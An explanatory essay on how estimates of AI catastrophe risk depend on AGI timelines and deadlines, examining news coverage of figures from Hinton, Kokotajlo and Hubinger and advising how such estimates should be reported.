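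Because the risk question has a deadline, some of this correlation could be an arrival effect, but only a small part. The latest year anyone gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2045, so most respondents must have been nearly certain of AGI by 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. The correlation implies that someone who expected AGI four years later than average gave a risk about six points lower. If those four years reduced the chance of AGI by 2100 from 97% to 95%, a risk of 34% would fall to 33.3%, which accounts for less than one of the six points.

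The rest could be partly chance. With only 59 people, a correlation this weak falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and differences in the AGI year account for about 6% of the variation in risk. The risk question also covered causes other than AI. Respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, which makes any real relationship harder to see. One wouldn't have counted a future in which AIs are in charge but human preferences still have a major influence.

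Selection could have made the correlation either weaker or stronger. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 has less reason to spend their career on AI safety now, unless they think it would be extremely dangerous. If so, summit attendees with late timelines would be more worried than most people with such timelines, making the correlation weaker there than among AI experts in general. But a commenter on the results complained that the organizers had invited people largely from one intellectual circle and given them widely read memos by its leading members. People who have absorbed more of that circle's views may have picked up both short timelines and high risk estimates, which would produce a negative correlation even if nobody had inferred one from the other.

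Fear of AI could also affect when people expect AGI to arrive. Someone who already fears AI may pay more attention to signs of rapid progress, or give more weight to the earliest plausible dates because those are the ones to prepare for. Or a third belief could affect both the expected date and the estimated risk. Someone who expects AI to improve itself very quickly will tend to expect AGI sooner and to doubt that humans could control it. That person might give the same risk whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2045.

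So the correlation compares people who differ in many ways, and it doesn't show how much any of them thinks the date matters. Lifland's poll is better for this because each participant gave a separate risk for each period. The same 37 people gave both sets of answers, so the fall in the median from 70% to 34% can't come from worried people having shorter timelines.

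## How have reports and commentators read changed timelines?

Most people learn about AI risk estimates from news stories, which rarely include the speaker's probability that AGI will arrive in the period the estimate covers. Readers of three widely covered stories between 2024 and 2026 could not tell whether the speaker had come to think AGI was more dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton partly denied that his estimate had changed. Daniel Kokotajlo had published new dates but no new risk estimate. Evan Hubinger gave one figure, with no earlier one for comparison.

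### Geoffrey Hinton: "Not really, 10 to 20"

Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, used to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10%. In December 2024, a BBC radio presenter asked whether his estimate had changed. According to netmartupdates' *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024), he answered, "Not really, 10 to 20". The presenter pointed out that this was higher. "If anything," Hinton said, adding that people have never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

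The Guardian reported that Geoffrey Hinton had raised his estimate of the chance of extinction and linked this to faster progress. Macao News (2024) also wrote that he had "upped" his prediction and that he said the technology was developing "much faster" than expected. Countercurrents' *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations* (2024) reported that he believed the chances of extinction were growing. By October 2026, the rise was being reported as background about him. In *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 wrote that he first gave 10% in 2023 and raised it a year later, but did not mention his "Not really" answer.

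The reporters had some basis for the link to speed, since Hinton did talk about the pace of progress in the same interview. But the reason he gave right after the number was about control. He asked how many examples there are of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. If that is a good argument, it applies whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2090, so it concerns conditional risk. He had also been making the argument for some time, so it explains why he thinks the risk is high better than why it would have gone up.

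Whether earlier arrival could explain the new figure depends on which end of the range he meant. If he meant 10%, his estimate hadn't changed. Suppose that when he first said 10%, he gave smarter-than-human AI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years. Earlier arrival alone could then raise his estimate to at most 20%, and only if he became certain that such AI would arrive within that period. To reach 15%, he would have had to raise the arrival probability to 75%, which is easier to believe of someone surprised by fast progress.

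The 10–20% may also not be Hinton's own view. In a 2024 video he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He called 10–20% a plausible figure after taking everyone's opinions into account. Suppose his own estimate was 55%, everyone else's averaged 5%, and he gave his own a fifth of the weight. The combined estimate would be 15%. If he then trusted himself slightly more and raised that weight to 30%, the combined estimate would rise to 20% without anyone changing their mind about AI. Liam Robins's figure rose for much the same reason, but unlike Hinton, he published his weights.

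His later figures look steady until you compare what they refer to.

| When | Event | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10% |
| December 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| April 2025 | AI takes control from humans | "Eventually" | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | 10% |
| October 2026 | Extinction | The coming decades | 10–20% |

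The April 2025 figure comes from TechSpot's report of a CBS interview. The change of event and the missing deadline should both raise the number, because humans could lose control without dying out and "eventually" is longer than 30 years. Yet he gave the same range. He also gave a new reason to raise conditional risk. PPC Land quotes him as saying that AI agents are "more dangerous" than AI that only answers questions, since agents can do things in the world. If he did raise his estimate of conditional risk, the range was too wide to show the change.

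PPC Land led with his timelines. He now expected superintelligence in 4 to 19 years, which the site called a significant acceleration compared with two years earlier. But his forecast had not moved since the previous June, when he said 5 to 20 years, as both ranges run from about 2029 to 2044. When a forecast is given in years from today, the number has to fall by one each year to keep the same date.

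News outlets had reported that June estimate in two very different ways. BNN Bloomberg (2024) ran a headline about a 50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, which concerns only whether such AI arrives. Benzinga turned the 5 to 20 years into a warning of a human "wipe out" in that time, although in the quotation Hinton goes straight on to talk about AI getting smarter than us. Someone who read only Benzinga's headline would have mistaken an estimate of when AI will surpass humans for an estimate of when humans will go extinct.

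The September 2026 figure came from another BBC interview, whose presenter asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he replied, adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes this accurately, but also reports that he told the BBC the probability is "over" 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) left out the ten-year horizon, so a reader who remembered "10 to 20" might think Hinton had become calmer. With the horizon included, he sounds more worried about the near future, because 15% spread evenly over 30 years is only about 5% per decade.

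凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that Hinton said his estimate had fallen from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten or fewer, and notes that he didn't explain the change. An earlier expected arrival is therefore a natural explanation for a higher ten-year figure. But he was agreeing with a number the presenter had put to him, so we can't treat it as a fresh estimate, or count Hinton and Hubinger as two independent sources for 10%.

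Hinton himself wouldn't want anyone to read these figures very precisely. According to Axios, he told CNN that people who give such probabilities are making "a wild guess". When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in September 2026 that the number had no basis in science, Hinton answered that he wasn't predicting anything. He only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could happen, and said it was like being told that a car has a 10% chance of overturning, in which case you wouldn't get in. Either 10% or 20%, over either ten years or thirty, would serve that purpose equally well.

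### Daniel Kokotajlo: a coding forecast becomes a doom date

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a new model of AI timelines, in which they changed their forecast of when AI would be able to do things such as automate coding, and when superintelligence would follow. But the Guardian's headline in January 2026 was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror offered to reveal "exactly how long is left".

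The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that several articles had implied it was once confident of AGI in 2027, when it had stressed its uncertainty from the start. It added that some had mistaken the default dates on its website, which came from Eli Lifland's assumptions, for the view of his colleague Kokotajlo, and that several had compared the year the group used to think most likely with a new forecast based on median assumptions.

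That last mistake can make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't changed. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030, so 2030 is the median. A journalist who quotes the most likely year at first and the median a year later will report a three-year delay, even if the forecast is the same. The median is usually later than the most likely year in AGI forecasts, because AGI can't arrive before today but could take a very long time.

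Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change.

| Median date for AGI | April 2025 | Summer 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | End of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 |

If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the group assumes in its own graph, Kokotajlo's date moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. News reports gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. A reader who compared that with the 2027 in the scenario's title would have seen a seven-year delay. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't shown its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's assumptions.

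The group's longer record puts Kokotajlo's median at around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November, and 2027 by the end of 2022. (The group worked out the first two dates from probabilities he had given for 2040, and the third is for a "point of no return", not AGI.) So even after the "delays", his median in January 2026 was roughly what it had been five years before, and still decades earlier than in 2018.

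The correction deals only with dates. None of these numbers is a probability of catastrophe, and the correction doesn't mention any change in how likely Kokotajlo thought AGI was to end badly. Some of the coverage made this clear. Despite its title, eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) said that the update didn't try to predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity. TechCentral.ie reported the news as a later date for superintelligence and said the revision had sidelined speculation about a date for extinction.

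The Guardian's headline is easier to defend than the group's complaint might suggest. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI wipes out humanity by the mid-2030s, not long after superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence comes later, that ending does too, so "delays timeline" is a fair description. But many readers will have taken the headline to mean that an expert on AI doom was now less worried about it.

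He may have been slightly less worried. In the 2022 poll described above, Kokotajlo put the risk at 90% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and at 75% if it arrived in the 2030s. If he still held those views and moved 20 percentage points of probability from the earlier period to the later one, his overall risk estimate would fall by three points. He does connect speed with danger, since eWeek reported that he saw the delay as a narrow window for action, which fits his group's plan for postponing superintelligence. But by his 2022 estimates, catastrophe was still more likely than not if AGI arrived in the 2030s.

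By April his dates had moved earlier again, and in November they moved earlier by much more. A reader who took the January story as good news about the danger would have had to take both updates as bad news, even though the group had published only new dates each time.

### Evan Hubinger: ten years become four

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade".

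The two deadlines sound alike but are almost six years apart. The end of the decade is December 2030, while the next decade runs to September 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both men in full under an opening line about AI destroying humans "this decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), a critique of such figures, quotes Hubinger and a few lines later restates his words as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". That combines Hubinger's number with something close to Coxon's deadline, although Hubinger hadn't mentioned 2030 and Coxon had given no probability.

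To see how much this changes the claim, take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% and suppose that the risk is the same every year.

| | By the end of 2030 | By September 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's claim | 4% | 10% |
| The claim as retold | 10% | 22% |

The retelling more than doubles the risk for either date. It can have just as large an effect on conditional risk. If superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and an 80% chance by September 2036, and any catastrophe follows at once, then a 10% risk within ten years implies a conditional risk of 12.5%, while a 10% risk by 2030 implies 25%. A reader who knew only Hubinger's timelines and the retold figure would think him twice as pessimistic about superintelligence as he is.

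The size of the error depends on those timelines. Someone who is nearly sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2028, and that we will quickly find out whether it is safe, would give almost the same number for both deadlines. "More than 10%" has no upper limit, so Hubinger could believe the retold version too, but it doesn't follow from what he wrote.

The slip also does little damage to Shendruk's main argument, that the number rests on no data and is only "a hunch with a percent sign". That objection would apply equally to 2036 and 2030. But a ten-year estimate is still different from a four-year one, and people were already acting on it. Gaydio reports that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter to Andy Burnham calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Countries might well be able to negotiate such a treaty in ten years but not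 in four.

Several reports attributed Hubinger's figure to the speed of AI progress. The BBC's story, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), began by saying that AI was "advancing so quickly" that Hubinger believed the risk exceeded 10%. His post supports this reading. He wrote that the self-improvement he worried about was "happening faster than we thought", which is a good reason for a higher ten-year figure. He also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one, which bears on conditional risk. He didn't say how much each reason contributed to his figure or what the figure had been a year earlier, so we can't attribute a change in it to either reason.

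In Fortune, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the concerns weren't necessarily new, since AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 had given a median 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome through loss of control, "a figure close to the one Hubinger cited". But the survey question had no time limit. On the log-normal curve fitted to the 2022 survey earlier, AGI had about a 16% chance of arriving within ten years. If AGI is certain to arrive eventually and catastrophe follows at once, a researcher who gave 10% with no time limit should have given about 1.6% for the next ten years. Hubinger's figure is more than six times that. Much of the difference could come from timelines, because an Anthropic researcher in 2026 probably gave superintelligence within ten years far better odds than 16%. Nolan was right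 that researchers had worried about this for years, but the comparison leaves out how much sooner some of them now expect superintelligence.

### The question on LessWrong

People outside journalism also find this confusing. Someone on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked why shorter timelines had led people to raise their P(doom). The answers disagreed with one another.

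Expecting AGI sooner is enough reason to raise P(doom) if the term means the chance of catastrophe by 2050. If it means the chance of catastrophe given AGI, anyone raising it needs a further argument, such as the loss of preparation time, and has to weigh that against reasons to think early AGI could be safer.

Many people have an unstated deadline in mind, often the length of their own life or their children's. Suppose a 35-year-old expects to live until about 2076 and thinks AGI has a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrives. If they raise the chance of AGI by 2076 from 50% to 90%, their own chance of dying this way rises from 10% to 18%. They have good reason to be more frightened, but humanity's chance of surviving AGI is still 80%. If AGI was always going to be built eventually, some of the risk that would have fallen on their grandchildren now falls on them.

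A nearer date can matter even when the probability stays the same. A 10% chance of dying in 2035 is worse than a 10% chance of dying in 2065, because anyone who would otherwise have lived through those thirty years stands to lose them. It also leaves less time to do anything about the risk. People who say they are more worried because AGI is close may mean this, and they are mistaken only if they infer from the nearer date that AGI itself has become more dangerous.

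In another forum comment, the writer was puzzled by an AI researcher who seemed to put the chance of misaligned AGI killing everyone by 2032 at about one in a million. The writer suggested several possible reasons. AGI might not exist by 2032, or a takeover might require much smarter AI that wouldn't exist by then. Misaligned AI might cause problems short of a takeover, or a takeover might leave some people alive. The first two reasons concern when AI arrives, and the other two concern conditional risk. The writer then asked for the probability of a violent takeover given AGI by 2032, which would show which kind of reason explained the low estimate.

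The number is so small that arithmetic alone partly answers the question. If the conditional risk were 10%, the chance of AGI by 2032 would have to be one in 100,000. Even the superforecasters of 2022, who badly underestimated AI progress, gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030. At 1%, the conditional risk would be one in 10,000. So whatever their timelines are, the researcher must think AGI arriving by 2032 would be very unlikely to kill everyone.

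### What a report needs to include

A report of a single estimate should state the event and the deadline in the speaker's own words. Extinction, loss of control and "doom" aren't interchangeable, and neither are "this decade" and "the next ten years".

Anyone reporting a change also needs the speaker's old figure for the same event over the same horizon. If the speaker has given only one figure, or has changed the horizon, they can't report that the risk has gone up. They also need the speaker's old and new estimates of the chance that the dangerous kind of AI arrives before the deadline. Many speakers won't have these numbers ready, but most can answer a simpler question: "If that AI does arrive, do you think it's more likely to end in catastrophe than you used to?" If the BBC presenter had asked Hinton this in December 2024, his "If anything" would have been much easier to interpret.

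When a forecaster has changed only a date, a news report can just give the new date. "Kokotajlo now expects AGI around the end of 2030, about two and a half years later than he did last April" works as a news story without mentioning human extinction. If he thinks the delay makes people safer, that is a separate claim, and the reporter can ask him why.

A journalist could explain such a change in two sentences: "She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 8%, up from 5% two years ago. She thinks advanced AI is more likely to arrive by then, but no more dangerous if it does."
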